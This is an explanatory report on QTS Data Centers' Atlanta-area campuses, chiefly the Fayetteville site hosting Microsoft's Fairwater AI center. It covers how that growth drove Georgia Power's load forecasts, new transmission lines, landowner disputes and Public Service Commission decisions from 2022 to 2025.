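# QTS Data Centers' metro Atlanta campuses and Georgia Power's large-load forecasts

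## QTS's Atlanta campuses and the power they need

QTS Data Centers, which the investment firm Blackstone bought in 2021, builds large data centers and rents space in them to other companies. It runs two long-established campuses in metro Atlanta, one in the city and one in the suburb of Suwanee. It is also building a much larger campus in Fayetteville, about 20 miles south of Atlanta, where Microsoft trains artificial intelligence (AI) models. Projects like this have led Georgia Power, the state's dominant electric utility, to raise its forecast of new demand from about 400 megawatts to more than 8,000 since 2023. The utility has also won approval for nearly 10,000 megawatts of new supply, most of it gas-fired. QTS's share of the demand is not public because Georgia Power redacts customers' names in its load reports.

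Georgia Power, a subsidiary of Southern Company, serves 2.8 million customers in all but four of Georgia's 159 counties, according to its *South Metro Atlanta communities to benefit from new transmission infrastructure projects* (2025). It is a regulated monopoly. Most homes and businesses in its territory cannot buy electricity from anyone else, and in exchange the company must serve them and answer to the Georgia Public Service Commission (PSC), which has five elected members.

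The PSC handles Georgia Power's requests in separate cases. In one, it rules on the integrated resource plan (IRP), the company's long-term plan for meeting forecast demand, which normally comes up every three years. In another, called certification, it approves particular power plants, batteries or purchase contracts. State law requires the company to prove that it needs them, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Environmental groups take PSC to court over Georgia Power data center expansion* (2026). The PSC sets rates in a third case. A forecast used for planning in one case can therefore affect customers' bills through another, years later.

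Under the "customer choice" exception in Georgia's Territorial Service Act, a large enough new customer may choose its electricity supplier, so utilities compete for it. Georgia Power draws up a private offer for each of these customers. The Southern Environmental Law Center, whose lawyers often oppose the company before the Public Service Commission, calls the result a "black box" in its *Motion for Commission Oversight of New Large Load Customer Contracts* (2025).

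### Three campuses

A megawatt is a million watts. It measures how fast a site draws electricity, not how much it uses over a month. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's largest AI data centers, compares a site of just under 50 megawatts to a small city such as Albany, New York, and one of more than 1,000 megawatts to San Diego.

Data center companies usually advertise only their IT load, or "critical capacity", which is the power used by the computers alone. Epoch AI estimates that chillers, pumps, power supplies and lights add 20 to 50 percent to that load at the sites it covers. A utility has to build for the full load, so it matters which figure is quoted.

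QTS has been in Suwanee since 2005 and in Atlanta since 2006, according to QTS's *Fayetteville, Georgia*. The Atlanta campus covers 99 acres about three miles northwest of downtown, next to the Fulton County Jail. It has four buildings, and QTS's *Atlanta 1* advertises 278 megawatts or more of critical capacity, with three dedicated Georgia Power substations planned on the site. Suwanee is smaller, at 53 acres and, as QTS lists it, 100 megawatts or more of planned critical capacity. (The company also plans campuses in Augusta and Blakely, well outside metro Atlanta.)

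Most of the tenants are not publicly known. One exception in Atlanta is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *xAI QTS Atlanta*, updated in August 2026, puts the company's cluster there at 12,448 AI chips and 17 megawatts of IT load, running since about February 2025. Those 17 megawatts are about 6 percent of the campus's advertised capacity. The cluster is small by industry standards; the company's first Memphis site has roughly 200,000 chips.

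The Fayetteville campus is much larger. In 2022 QTS bought 615 acres there for $153.8 million, according to CommercialSearch's *QTS Plans Record-Setting Data Center Campus in Atlanta Suburb*. The seller was the Fayette County Development Authority, a local agency that recruits employers. Early press reports, which did not yet name QTS, put the project at 250 megawatts and 1.5 million square feet, according to Data Center Dynamics' *QTS confirmed as behind 250MW data center mega project in Fayetteville, Georgia*. Both figures were soon out of date. When the city council approved a development agreement, city staff expected about 7 million square feet at full buildout, according to The Citizen's *Fayetteville approves development agreement for 612-acre QTS Data Center*.

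In January 2026 a QTS company filed plans to expand the campus by another 2 million square feet on 313 acres to the east, and the city council took up the agreement for that land in October, according to Baxtel's trade database entry *QTS*.

### What Fayetteville was told

In a September 2022 report on the site addressed to the city of Fayetteville, Kimley-Horn and Associates, an engineering firm working for QTS, wrote that the servers would need 756 megawatts and that the campus would use existing transmission lines. The report did not give the requirement for the whole site, which was 1,400 megawatts. Bloomberg's *Blackstone’s Data-Center Ambitions School a City on AI Power Strains*, published in late 2024, reported both figures. The whole site's requirement is about what a million American households use, and more than either of the two new reactors at Georgia Power's Plant Vogtle can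 produce.

Bloomberg attributed the difference to the power needed to cool and run the buildings, but that probably does not explain all of it. The full figure is 1.85 times the IT load, while Epoch AI's usual allowance of 20 to 50 percent would bring 756 megawatts to between 910 and 1,130. The rest might be headroom, or room for denser computing than the engineers had assumed; Bloomberg gave no breakdown. The Southern Environmental Law Center made a cruder estimate that is close to the full figure. It multiplied 6.6 million square feet by a rule of thumb of 0.2 megawatts per thousand square feet and got 1,320 megawatts.

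QTS and some local officials disagree about what the company disclosed about the project's power needs, and when. Several local authorities told Bloomberg that QTS hardly discussed power during the land negotiations. "We were told that what they had there was sufficient," said Mayor Ed Johnson. He still thought the project was a win for the city, but said officials would have talked more about where to put it had they known. QTS replied that it had been transparent, that quoting critical capacity is standard in the industry, and that it had told Georgia Power about the 1.4 gigawatts from the beginning. People close to QTS said the company had based what it told local officials on information from Georgia Power. Georgia Power said that it does not discuss customers' confidential load levels with local officials, and that the project had evolved over several years.

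QTS gave the city one number and the utility another, and the utility's confidentiality policy kept the second from reaching the city. It is unclear from the accounts who first concluded that the existing lines would be enough. One clue is a page in Georgia Power's ten-year transmission plan, filed in February 2024 and attached to the Law Center's motion. It lists a new substation and new lines under QTS Fayetteville's transmission needs, with a start date of June 2023, and marks the entry "No Change" from the previous year's plan. If that label is accurate, Georgia Power's planners had listed the new lines within months of the engineers' report and more than a year before key city officials saw a route.

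Customer choice may explain part of the confusion. In a July 2025 interview reported in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The data center boom is transforming Georgia*, Niki Vanderslice, who heads the county development authority, said QTS chose a different utility from the one the county had expected when it advertised the site, which required more power infrastructure. The article does not name the other supplier. Vanderslice thought the area would benefit from a sturdier grid. Still, it is hard to believe that any supplier could have served 1.4 gigawatts from the existing lines.

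Chris Womack, Southern Company's chief executive, told Bloomberg that Fayetteville was likely to be "at or near the top" of all the projects Georgia Power serves. Customer names are redacted in the utility's forecast, so his remark is one of the few public clues to how much QTS contributes to it.

### Microsoft moves in

The first known tenant in Fayetteville is Microsoft. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft announced that a new AI data center in the Atlanta area, the second of a design it calls Fairwater, had begun operating in October 2025. It did not give an address, and QTS does not disclose its customers. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution identified the location through an open records request, which showed that the only suitable site in Fayetteville with permits for data center occupancy was on the QTS campus. The city had issued a certificate for the first building there in May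 and another on completion in September.

Fairwater is built for training, in which a company creates a new AI model by running vast amounts of data through it. Each chip works on a slice of the data and must share its results with all the others before the next step, so one delay leaves the rest idle. Microsoft packs the chips into two-story buildings to keep the cables short, and links the Atlanta site to its sister site in Wisconsin by dedicated fiber so that both can work on the same job. It built so far from Wisconsin because of the land and power available. Microsoft named OpenAI, its own AI teams and its Copilot products as users of the wider network. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* describes OpenAI as a likely user of the Atlanta site in particular.

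In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the site's first two buildings could support 321 megawatts of IT load. In June 2026 it judged that the third and fourth were also running, which raised the total to 636 megawatts. That was still its estimate in late November 2026, when Fairwater Atlanta ranked fifth by IT load among the AI data centers Epoch AI knew of.

These numbers come largely from satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers look for the cooling equipment outside each building and estimate the capacity of one unit from features such as the number and size of its fans. They multiply by the number of units, then divide by an overhead factor, because some of the heat comes from power supplies and lights rather than computers. Epoch AI expects such estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, which gives a range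 of roughly 450 to 890 megawatts for Fayetteville. The researchers have misread the Fairwater design before: they first mistook the coolers in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size.

The estimate also measures capacity, not consumption. Adding 20 to 40 percent for cooling and other uses gives a total peak load of about 760 to 890 megawatts, and Epoch AI finds that such sites typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity. Georgia Power's meters would show the actual draw, but the company does not publish it.

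Epoch AI's estimate is uncertain, but if its central figure is right, four buildings already hold five-sixths of the IT load that the engineers gave for the entire campus in 2022. Satellite images from May 2026 showed two more shells going up, and Epoch AI does not know whose they are. So 756 megawatts now looks too low for the finished campus, while 1.4 gigawatts of full load looks plausible. Neither figure includes the eastern expansion, which came later.

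### The new lines

Electricity travels long distances at high voltage because the wires then need less current to carry the same power and lose less energy as heat. Georgia's largest lines run at 500 kilovolts (kV), and substations step this down to 230 kV and lower. To serve Fayetteville, Georgia Power planned a new substation, Ashley Park, which cuts into an existing 500 kV line and contains two large transformers. Two new 230 kV lines, each about six miles long, run from there to substations at the QTS site. The 2024 plan gave April 2026 as the date of need, and in December 2025 Georgia Power still expected to finish the lines in spring 2026.

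Microsoft's first two buildings started up before the new lines were due, and the second two started up soon after the lines' planned completion. The first two presumably ran on existing lines. If so, the engineers' statement about existing lines may have been true for the first phase of the campus, but not for all of it.

The second project, the 500 kV Ashley Park–Wansley line, is much longer. It will run 35 miles from the new substation through Fayette, Fulton, Coweta and Heard counties to Plant Wansley, a former coal plant where Georgia Power is adding gas turbines and batteries. The line first appeared in public planning documents in December 2024, with a date of 2029. Georgia Power now plans to start clearing land in early 2027 and to finish in the second quarter of 2028.

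The Southern Environmental Law Center called both projects "plainly caused" by QTS's Fayetteville campus. Georgia Power denies on its project web page, *Ashley Park*, that this line serves any specific customer or facility, and a spokesman told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it might supply data centers, factories and new homes. The planning documents say the line is meant to prevent thermal overloads "under contingency", which occur when another line or piece of equipment fails and the remaining lines have to carry more current than they safely can.

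The 230 kV lines are clearly tied to QTS, since Georgia Power's own planners filed them under its name. The Wansley line's link to QTS is less certain. It ends at a substation that QTS's demand brought about, but an overload depends on everything that flows through the area, including the output of the new gas plants and the load of every other customer. The case that the line exists for data centers in general is much stronger. Bob Sherrier, a lawyer at the Law Center, pointed out in The Macon Melody's *Georgia Power has a massive plan for new power lines* that the utility's 2022 plan had about 50 miles of new high-voltage routes statewide over ten years, compared with more than 1,000 miles now. Georgia Power spokesperson Meredith Stone said in the same article that data centers make up 80 percent of the growth the company sees in Georgia.

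In July 2026, CBS News' *Georgia family says they're forced to sell home* (2026) attributed to Georgia Power an estimate that 70 to 80 percent of the power on the line would help serve data centers. When Hong (2026) asked about the estimate for Fortune's *‘My childhood home is being taken’*, a Georgia Power representative could not confirm it. The figure may be the statewide share applied to a single line. Whether a line is for one customer or for the whole system affects who pays for it.

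### Landowners along the routes

A power company that wants to cross private land usually buys an easement, a permanent right to use a strip of the land while the owner keeps the title. If the owner refuses, Georgia Power can use eminent domain to force a sale, with compensation.

Most people in Fayetteville learned about the 230 kV lines in 2024, when Georgia Power's staff came to buy land rights. Bloomberg counted more than 100 affected properties along the planned route. *Rally against data center power lines desecrating historic church, neighborhoods*, an opinion piece by opponents in The Citizen, put the number at more than 150. Key city officials did not see the details until May, after talks with residents had begun. Hannah Schilsky, a homeowner who organized her neighbors, said the company first offered her $2,800 for an easement that would have meant losing all the trees in her front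 yard. By the fall it was offering about $140,000. Hopeful Primitive Baptist Church, founded in 1825, objected that the line would cross its grounds. Georgia Power disputed this, and in October its staff visited the church to make clear that the line would run across the street.

Residents also asked for underground cables, but Georgia Power said these would take too long and cost too much. In October a group drove to Atlanta to appeal to the PSC, but the commission has no authority over where a utility puts its lines. It does approve the broad plan, and the IRP it passed in July 2025 includes the 1,000 miles of new transmission. The Fayetteville lines went up along Graves Road and New Hope Road, where WSB-TV found homeowners living beneath poles nearly 200 feet tall.

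A similar dispute arose beside the Atlanta campus in spring 2025, when more than 100 residents of the Howell Station neighborhood confronted Georgia Power over two high-voltage lines to a substation on QTS land. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that residents learned of the lines only when crews began cutting down trees. A Georgia Power executive said none of the utility's substations serves only one customer, but residents pointed to QTS's website, which advertised the campus's own substation.

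The Wansley line has spread the conflict across four counties. In an October letter, Georgia Power (2025) told residents that the line was coming and that it was still working on the route. The project affects more than 330 properties, including 21 homes according to WSB-TV's *New Georgia Power lines could affect hundreds of properties* and nearly 30 according to Hong. Rachael Maszk, who lives on two acres in Fayette County, learned in March 2026 that the company wanted about a third of her land. In May, a video by a Coweta County woman who said Georgia Power was taking her childhood home drew millions of views and the attention of Republican politicians. The company later settled with her mother.

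Georgia Power says it opens negotiations at 125 percent of appraised value and uses eminent domain only as a last resort, in less than 1 percent of its land deals. It told Hong it had used eminent domain five times in the past year, never for a home. That count leaves out people who sold because they expected to lose eventually, as two households in one Coweta neighborhood did, according to a neighbor who spoke to The Macon Melody. Sherrier, the Law Center's attorney, said Georgia law allows all of this and only the legislature, which next meets in full session in January 2027, could change the rules.

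## 2022 to 2024: the forecast rises from 400 to 6,600 megawatts

In January 2022 Georgia Power filed a regular IRP using a load forecast made in August 2021, before QTS bought its land in Fayetteville. The company expected its winter peak, the season's highest demand, to grow by less than 400 megawatts between the winters of 2023/24 and 2030/31. In an unscheduled update in October 2023, it forecast 6,600 megawatts of growth over the same period, about 17 times as much (Georgia Power, 2023).

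Nearly all of the growth came from large-load customers. From 2017 to 2020, new large customers that chose Georgia Power accounted for about 100 megawatts a year. The figure rose to 336 megawatts in 2021 and 2,197 in 2022, and exceeded 1,700 in the first eight months of 2023. Some single projects exceeded 1,000 megawatts. Without the new large loads, the forecast peak rises only from 15,258 megawatts in the first of those winters to 15,302 in the last.

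The next regular plan was not due until January 2025, and the filing surprised many people, according to Drawdown Georgia's *Tracking Energy Policy in Georgia*. PSC rules require a utility to amend its plan when it wants capacity the commission has not approved. Georgia Power now expected to run short in the winter of 2025/26 instead of 2028/29. Competitive bidding usually takes two to two and a half years, so the company asked to skip it and build or buy the new supply directly.

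PSC staff thought the company could have avoided some of the rush. Newsome, Hayet and Wellborn (2024) pointed out in *Direct Testimony and Exhibits* that Georgia Power had won much of the new load during 2022 but first told staff of the large increase on June 27, 2023. Georgia Power said that its August 2022 forecast was only 1,100 megawatts higher than the previous one, and that the date of the shortage did not change until June 2023. But the PSC had approved a round of bidding in July 2022, which the company could have started without a new forecast.

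### From a list of projects to a forecast

Utilities normally forecast demand from past trends in the economy, the number of customers and how much each one uses. These trends help little with data centers, which arrive a few at a time and have no local history on this scale. In January 2023 Georgia Power therefore built the Load Realization Model, which starts from a list of specific projects. Trokey, Kelly and Pol (2024) reviewed the model for PSC staff in *Direct Testimony and Exhibits*. The version used for the October filing covered 51 prospective projects. Data centers made up about three-quarters of the 2030 load announced for these projects.

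The model works like this:

1. Each customer states how much power it wants and when. The model turns this into a schedule for every quarter through 2042.
2. Georgia Power sets three probabilities for the project: that the customer picks Georgia, that it picks Georgia Power as its supplier, and that the project goes ahead after the customer signs a contract. Multiplied together, they give its chance of success. The software then draws a yes or a no with those odds. A "no" removes all of the project's load, which is how the model handles cancellation.
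3. If the project goes ahead, the software draws the share of the announced load that will actually appear. The draw comes from a triangular distribution, which Georgia Power defines by a lowest, a most likely and a highest value for each industry.
4. A similar draw, in months, pushes the project's schedule back to allow for delay.
5. The software adds up the load of all the projects, then repeats the whole exercise 100,000 times.

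Half of the 100,000 totals fall below the 50th percentile, or P50, and 95 percent fall below the 95th, or P95. Georgia Power planned for P95 and added that amount to its ordinary forecast. If the assumptions are right, demand has only a 5 percent chance of exceeding P95, which does not mean that 95 percent of the projects arrive.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten data centers each request 100 megawatts. Each has an 80 percent chance of choosing Georgia, a 70 percent chance of choosing Georgia Power and a 90 percent chance of going ahead after signing, so each has about a 50 percent chance of success (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9). Those that go ahead use 75 percent of what they requested. In the median run, five projects arrive and use 375 megawatts, which is P50. Seven or fewer arrive in just under 95 percent of the runs, so P95 is eight projects, and the utility would plan for 600 of the 1,000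 megawatts requested. If a run delays one project from December 2028 to the following June, its 75 megawatts drop out of the total for the winter of 2028/29 and return in the winter of 2029/30.

The actual discount from pipeline to forecast was also large. The whole pipeline was about 17,000 megawatts when Georgia Power filed the update, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Adopting Stipulated Agreement*, though some of that load may have been due after 2031.

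### Objections to the forecast

Georgia Power redacted the model's probabilities, load shares and delays, so PSC staff could check them but the public cannot. Trokey and colleagues found the general method reasonable but thought the assumptions brought in too much load too soon. The company said the values came from its "informed judgement" and that it had no historical data for growth like this.

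Staff objected most to how Georgia Power treated data centers. The company assumed that data centers and cryptocurrency miners would use a larger share of their announced load than factories, because they run continuously, while a factory rarely has every motor and heater on at once. This is plausible, but a data center can run continuously without using all the capacity it reserved, and the company offered no measurements. Staff also thought the delays Georgia Power assumed were too short. They cited a report by CBRE, a property firm, that put construction times for data centers at two to six years, up from one to three years in 2015–2020. Georgia Power had not changed its delay assumption since the first version of the model.

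Georgia Power told the PSC that it had "won" 14 of the 51 projects, which staff took to total about 4,000 megawatts. It produced agreements for only 16 projects, and only three of those had anything firmer than a request for electric service. A request commits the customer to buy from Georgia Power if it builds, but not to build, to start by a certain date or to use a certain amount of electricity.

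PSC rules also call for low, middle and high growth cases, but Georgia Power had filed only one. Much of the forecast relied on proprietary software, and staff could not access the program that converts yearly energy use into peak demand. They asked for fuller documentation, quarterly updates and a system to track what became of each project.

Staff then reran the model with the same load shares for every industry and longer delays for data centers, which lowered the winter 2028/29 peak by nearly 1,500 megawatts. The table gives the main versions, all from the testimony of Trokey and colleagues.

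| Forecast of winter peak (megawatts) | 2028/29 | 2030/31 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 IRP | 15,760 | 15,960 |
| 2023 update as filed, P95 | 20,551 | 21,880 |
| 2023 update, P50 | 19,412 | 20,296 |
| PSC staff's assumptions, P95 | 19,084 | 20,375 |
| PSC staff's assumptions, P80 | 18,504 | 19,627 |
| 2023 update without new large loads | 15,551 | 15,302 |

Staff accepted P95 as a planning level but warned that it raised the risk of building too much at customers' expense. In *Direct Testimony of Chelsea Hotaling*, Hotaling (2024) rejected P95 on behalf of Georgia Interfaith Power and Light, a faith-based environmental group. She argued that the PSC should approve only enough supply for P50, the usual basis for utility planning. Georgia Power already keeps a reserve of about 25 percent above its forecast winter peak, partly to cover forecasting errors. More than half of the announced load was outside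 its territory, where it had no duty to serve. It could delay or turn away some of these customers if it built too little, but existing customers would pay for the surplus if it built too much.

Georgia Power's witnesses answered that spare capacity was scarce in the market, that some of their estimates had doubled during 2023 and that there was "a lot more risk on the upper side." They also said they had chosen P95 because "it supports the ask that we have in front of this Commission." Hotaling replied that the model was already designed to capture rapid growth, which would mean that choosing a high percentile because of rapid growth counts that growth twice.

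Later forecasts give Georgia Power some support. Georgia Power's *Georgia Public Service Commission approves plan to reliably, economically meet the energy* (2025) put peak demand at the end of 2030 about 2,600 megawatts above the 2023 projection. But this compares one forecast with another, and Newsome and colleagues found that the company had overestimated its weather-adjusted load in each of the past 18 years. Georgia Power had answered the same criticism in 2022 by saying that past overestimates did not mean it would overestimate in the future.

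Staff's P95 forecast for the winter of 2030/31 is within 100 megawatts of the P50 forecast that Hotaling favored. Both are at least 1,500 megawatts below Georgia Power's filed forecast, a gap larger than the output of the gas turbines the company wanted to build.

### Downward pressure on rates

Georgia Power told the PSC that the new customers would put "downward pressure on rates" because they would pay more than it cost to serve them, leaving less for everyone else to cover. It estimated that in 2028 the growth would add $860 million in revenue and $620 million in costs, which would save a typical household $4.30 a month.

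Smith and Deitchman (2024) examined this claim for PSC staff in *Direct Testimony and Exhibits* and found that it treated all customers as one group. The PSC sets separate rates for households, small businesses and large users, using a cost-of-service study that divides the company's costs among these classes by formula. The formula could assign part of the cost of new power plants to households, while the revenue from data centers counted only toward the large users' class. Households could then pay more even if Georgia Power as a whole took in more than it spent.

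The estimate covered only three years and ignored higher fuel costs, according to Newsome and colleagues. It also left out transmission lines, except for work for the new gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center later used prices from other regions to put the cost of the Ashley Park substation and the line to Plant Wansley at roughly $319 million. Customers would repay such a sum over decades, so it would not cancel the estimated benefit by itself, but Fayetteville is only one of many projects.

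At the hearing, Commissioner Tricia Pridemore asked how the company could move from saying rates were unlikely to increase to saying they "will not increase". Jeffrey Grubb, a Georgia Power witness, said the revenue estimate assumed less load than the supply plan did, which left some headroom. His colleague Lee Evans said the cost of the new plants would fall over time while revenue held steady or grew. Neither promised that rates would not rise. The headroom guards against overestimating revenue, but it does not affect how the PSC divides costs among customer classes.

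### What the PSC approved in April 2024

Staff had advised the PSC to approve two power purchases and put everything else out to bid. But in late March 2024 they signed a stipulation with Georgia Power that gave the company most of what it wanted. The PSC adopted it on April 16.

| Supply | Size | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase from Mississippi Power, a sister company | 750 megawatts | January 2024 to December 2028 |
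| Purchase from the Santa Rosa gas plant in Florida | Up to 230 megawatts | From approval to December 2028 |
| Three gas turbines at Plant Yates | Up to 1,400 megawatts | Due December 2026, May 2027 and August 2027 |
| Batteries at Robins and Moody Air Force Bases | 128 and 49.5 megawatts | Planned for November 2026 |

The Yates units are simple-cycle turbines, which start quickly and run mainly when demand is high. They still needed certification, which the PSC granted on August 20, 2024. By then their expected output was about 1,300 megawatts, with each turbine producing 441 megawatts on gas or 351 on diesel, according to the PSC's *Order Granting Certification of Plant Yates Units 8*. Newsome and colleagues noted that the grid could take only 600 megawatts from the new units until Georgia Power finished upgrades, expected in summer 2028.

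Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *Georgia Power “October surprise” IRP Update* urged the PSC to delay the turbines until the 2025 IRP and make them compete with other bids. In the certification case, the group and the Sierra Club also warned about volatile gas prices. The commissioners refused to wait, writing that "time is of the essence".

Georgia Power had also asked to build up to 1,000 megawatts of batteries itself by the end of 2027. The PSC required competitive bids for 500 megawatts of that and rejected a project that combined 200 megawatts of batteries with a solar farm. It certified the two air-base projects, along with other batteries, in December 2024.

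In return, Georgia Power accepted several conditions. In its next rate case, it had to count at least the forecast revenue from new large customers for 2026 through 2028, even if less came in. The Georgia Public Service Commission valued this at no less than $2.89 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours, though other costs can still push bills up. The company also had to file a cost-of-service study showing how it would split the new costs and revenue among customer groups. It could not charge customers for overruns at Yates unless it proved that events beyond its control, such as a hurricane or a change in law, had caused them. The commission also refused to let it postpone some costs of the two power purchases into later rates.

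Georgia Power now files quarterly large-load reports, as staff had recommended. A 2025 settlement, *Stipulation*, continued the reports and added details to them on new projects and signed contracts.

The commissioners wrote that "substantial empirical evidence" showed the load was coming. By the time of the October filing, customers with more than 3,600 megawatts of demand had chosen Georgia Power, and nearly 3,000 megawatts of that was under construction. Another 2,602 megawatts had followed. Construction is much better evidence than a request for service, although the order doesn't break the figures down by customer. Georgia CEO's *Georgia PSC Finalizes and Approves Georgia Power’s 2023 IRP Update* (2024) reported a projected net benefit of more than $500 million for 2026 through 2028, or downward pressure of about 1.6 percent on rates.

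### How much of the forecast was QTS?

The Fayetteville campus was probably among the 51 projects, though their names are redacted and the evidence is indirect. Its grid work had a start date of June 2023, three months before Georgia Power finished the forecast, and it would be odd to plan lines for a customer left out of that forecast. Southern's chief executive also ranked the campus highly, and the update mentions projects of more than 1,000 megawatts. Both suggest that the campus was included.

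The whole site's requirement of 1.4 gigawatts equals 21 percent of the 6,600 megawatts of forecast growth. By late 2024, 25 customers had committed to 8,046 megawatts, according to a quarterly report cited by the Southern Environmental Law Center. The site's requirement is 17 percent of that total. These percentages give a sense of scale, but neither is QTS's actual share.

The 6,600 megawatts is a risk-adjusted figure, while 1.4 gigawatts is the campus's full requirement. A fair comparison would reduce the 1.4 gigawatts to reflect the campus's chance of success and expected load share, which are secret. Even with those numbers, the model would not give a reliable forecast for QTS alone. Trokey and colleagues caution against reading its results project by project because the mix of projects in the total changes from run to run. QTS is also building the campus in phases, and the forecast includes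 only load that arrives by the winter of 2030/31. The forecast is also for winter, when a data center probably needs less power for cooling than in summer.

The committed total looks like a closer match because it appears to add up the full amounts customers requested. But it is unclear whether QTS had committed to the full 1.4 gigawatts by then or only to the first buildings. Both ratios also leave out any growth at the Atlanta and Suwanee campuses, which would raise QTS's share.

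The Fayetteville campus's full requirement is more than four times the average for the 25 committed customers, which was about 320 megawatts, and slightly more than the three new turbines at Yates will produce together.

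## 2025: new contract rules and approval of 9,885 megawatts

During the 2023 update case, Georgia Power told the PSC that its existing rates gave it the tools to make large customers cover the cost of serving them. In December 2024, it asked for new tools to address the risk that a data center uses less power than planned, or closes early, after the company has built plants and lines for it.

### The January 2025 rules

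The rules cover customers with an expected peak demand of 100 megawatts or more on one tract of land or adjoining tracts, so a developer cannot avoid them by splitting a campus into smaller accounts. Georgia Power (2024) asked for permission to set minimum bills, require longer contracts, demand financial security and recover costs it has already incurred from customers that leave early. The PSC approved the request unanimously on January 23, 2025. The change allowed contracts to run for 15 years instead of five, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission (2025).

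Under the new wording, Georgia Power "may require" minimum bills and longer contract terms when it "deems it appropriate". The PSC added that the company must use this discretion to protect existing customers from "any of the costs" of adding large customers. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution pointed out that the rates data centers pay did not change.

The Georgia Public Service Commission's April *Order on Georgia Power Company's Revision to Rules and Regulations* settled how the minimum bill works. In each billing period, the customer pays its bill at ordinary rates or the minimum, whichever is higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data center's minimum is $10 million a month. If its bill at ordinary rates is $12 million at full use, it pays $12 million. If it runs half empty and that bill falls to $7 million, it pays $10 million. If it leaves with five years remaining on its contract,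 it owes 60 months of minimum bills, or $600 million.

The PSC can raise ordinary rates later, but not the minimum in a signed contract. If a power plant costs more than expected, a customer that has already left does not pay the difference.

Georgia Power must file each of these contracts at least 30 days before signing it. If PSC staff do not object within 30 days, the contract counts as approved. If they do object, it still goes through unless the commissioners act within another 30 days. Staff found the method for setting minimum bills reasonable in concept, but Georgia Power had not given them a calculation they could replicate. The process has since had some effect. Kann and Swartz (2026) reported in *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* that in August 2026 staff approved OpenAI's contract for a data center near Savannah with added protections for other customers.

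The rules probably do not bind QTS's original contract for Fayetteville. The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Approving Revisions to Georgia Power Company's Rules and Regulations* describes them as applying to "new customers" and does not mention earlier contracts. The Southern Environmental Law Center inferred that QTS had already signed, because Georgia Power was planning the substation and lines for the campus. The contract may contain its own protections, but it is confidential. If QTS needs a new contract of 100 megawatts or more for its eastern expansion, the rules would presumably cover it.

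It is also unclear how many other customers signed contracts under the old rules. By December 2025, Georgia Power had filed contracts for more than 3,000 megawatts under the new rules. Some of the customers behind the 8,046 megawatts committed by late 2024 had only requested service and may have signed since.

### Who pays for the Fayetteville lines

The Southern Environmental Law Center filed its motion on January 10, 2025, while Georgia Power's request was pending, and used the Fayetteville campus as its main example. Georgia Power treats the cost of transmission projects as a trade secret, so the center used prices from MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest and parts of the South. At those prices, a substation for a 537-megawatt customer would cost $158 million and 35 miles of 500 kV line would cost $143.5 million to $178.5 million. The total is about $319 million, using the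 midpoint for the line. This may be too low, because the Fayetteville site's full requirement is 2.6 times that of the MISO customer and the center listed no separate price for the two 230 kV lines.

Georgia Power divides such costs into "local" and "upstream". Local costs are for equipment that benefits only the new customer, and Georgia Power assigns them entirely to that customer. Upstream costs are for equipment that also benefits others. The company allocates these to the new customer according to its "marginal use of the system", roughly how much the customer adds to what the grid must carry. In a December 2023 answer to PSC staff, Georgia Power wrote that it prepares each offer to recover the local costs and the allocated upstream costs in full.

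Classifying equipment as local or upstream can greatly change how much QTS pays. Suppose QTS's allocated share of upstream costs were 50 percent, a figure invented for illustration. If the substation were local and the Wansley line upstream, QTS would pay about $239 million of the $319 million. If both were upstream, it would pay about $160 million.

The center argued that Georgia Power can take a cost out of the local category by identifying just one other customer who benefits. The utility also has a reason to do so, because it competes with other utilities for large customers and a lower offer is more likely to win. Georgia Power had told Fayetteville residents that the upgrades for the data center would "benefit the entire community", which the center took as a sign that everyone would pay.

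The center overstated its case when it wrote that all customers pay for upstream projects, since Georgia Power says the new customer still pays an allocated share. But a company witness had also testified that customers together pay for transmission that benefits all of them. The dispute is about the size of QTS's share, which only the company and the PSC can check.

The center also noted that Georgia Power made its offer to QTS before the Wansley line appeared in public plans. The timing does not prove that the offer excluded the line's cost, because a charge based on general use of the grid could cover part of a line not yet planned. But that charge could also be too low, and a signed contract might make it hard to correct.

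The center wanted the PSC to review rate terms before Georgia Power signed new contracts, examine existing contracts and adopt a policy that recruiting large customers must not raise other customers' costs. The PSC's January order did not mention the motion, and it approved a rule change that the center opposed as too broad. But the PSC's condition about existing customers is close to the policy the center proposed, and since April PSC staff have seen new contracts before Georgia Power signs them. The PSC did not order a review of old contracts, so QTS's share of the cost is still unknown.

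### The 2025 plan and the rate freeze

Georgia Power filed its regular IRP on January 31, 2025, with a forecast of about 8,200 megawatts of growth over six years, according to S&P Global (2025). The Georgia Public Service Commission's *2025 Data Center Fact Sheet* (2025) later listed the 2025 forecast as 8,500 megawatts. Other figures from that year are higher or lower, partly because they cover different periods, so the forecasts cannot simply be subtracted from one another.

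| Forecast | Growth in winter peak (megawatts) | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 6,600 | 2023/24 to 2030/31 | about 940 |
| January 2025 | about 8,200 | 2024/25 to 2030/31 | about 1,370 |
| February 2025 | 9,354 | 2024/25 to 2031/32 | about 1,340 |
| September 2025 | 8,448 | 2025/26 to 2030/31 | about 1,690 |

The September forecast, which Georgia Power (2025) announced along with its first contracts under the new rules, shows faster annual growth than the February forecast. Its total growth is about 900 megawatts lower because it covers five years instead of seven.

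PSC staff still doubted Georgia Power's forecast. Robert Trokey, who heads the commission's electric unit, said it was "very likely skewed" to show more load than would probably arrive, and sooner, according to The Center Square's *Public Service Commission green lights Georgia Power plan* (2025). In July staff nevertheless signed a stipulation on the plan with the company. Walmart, a manufacturers' association and federal agencies also supported the stipulation, which let Georgia Power seek certification of up to 8,500 megawatts from a round of competitive bidding. The PSC approved the plan that month and kept several old coal and gas units open. Delaying retirements at Plants Scherer and Gaston alone added about 928 megawatts through 2034.

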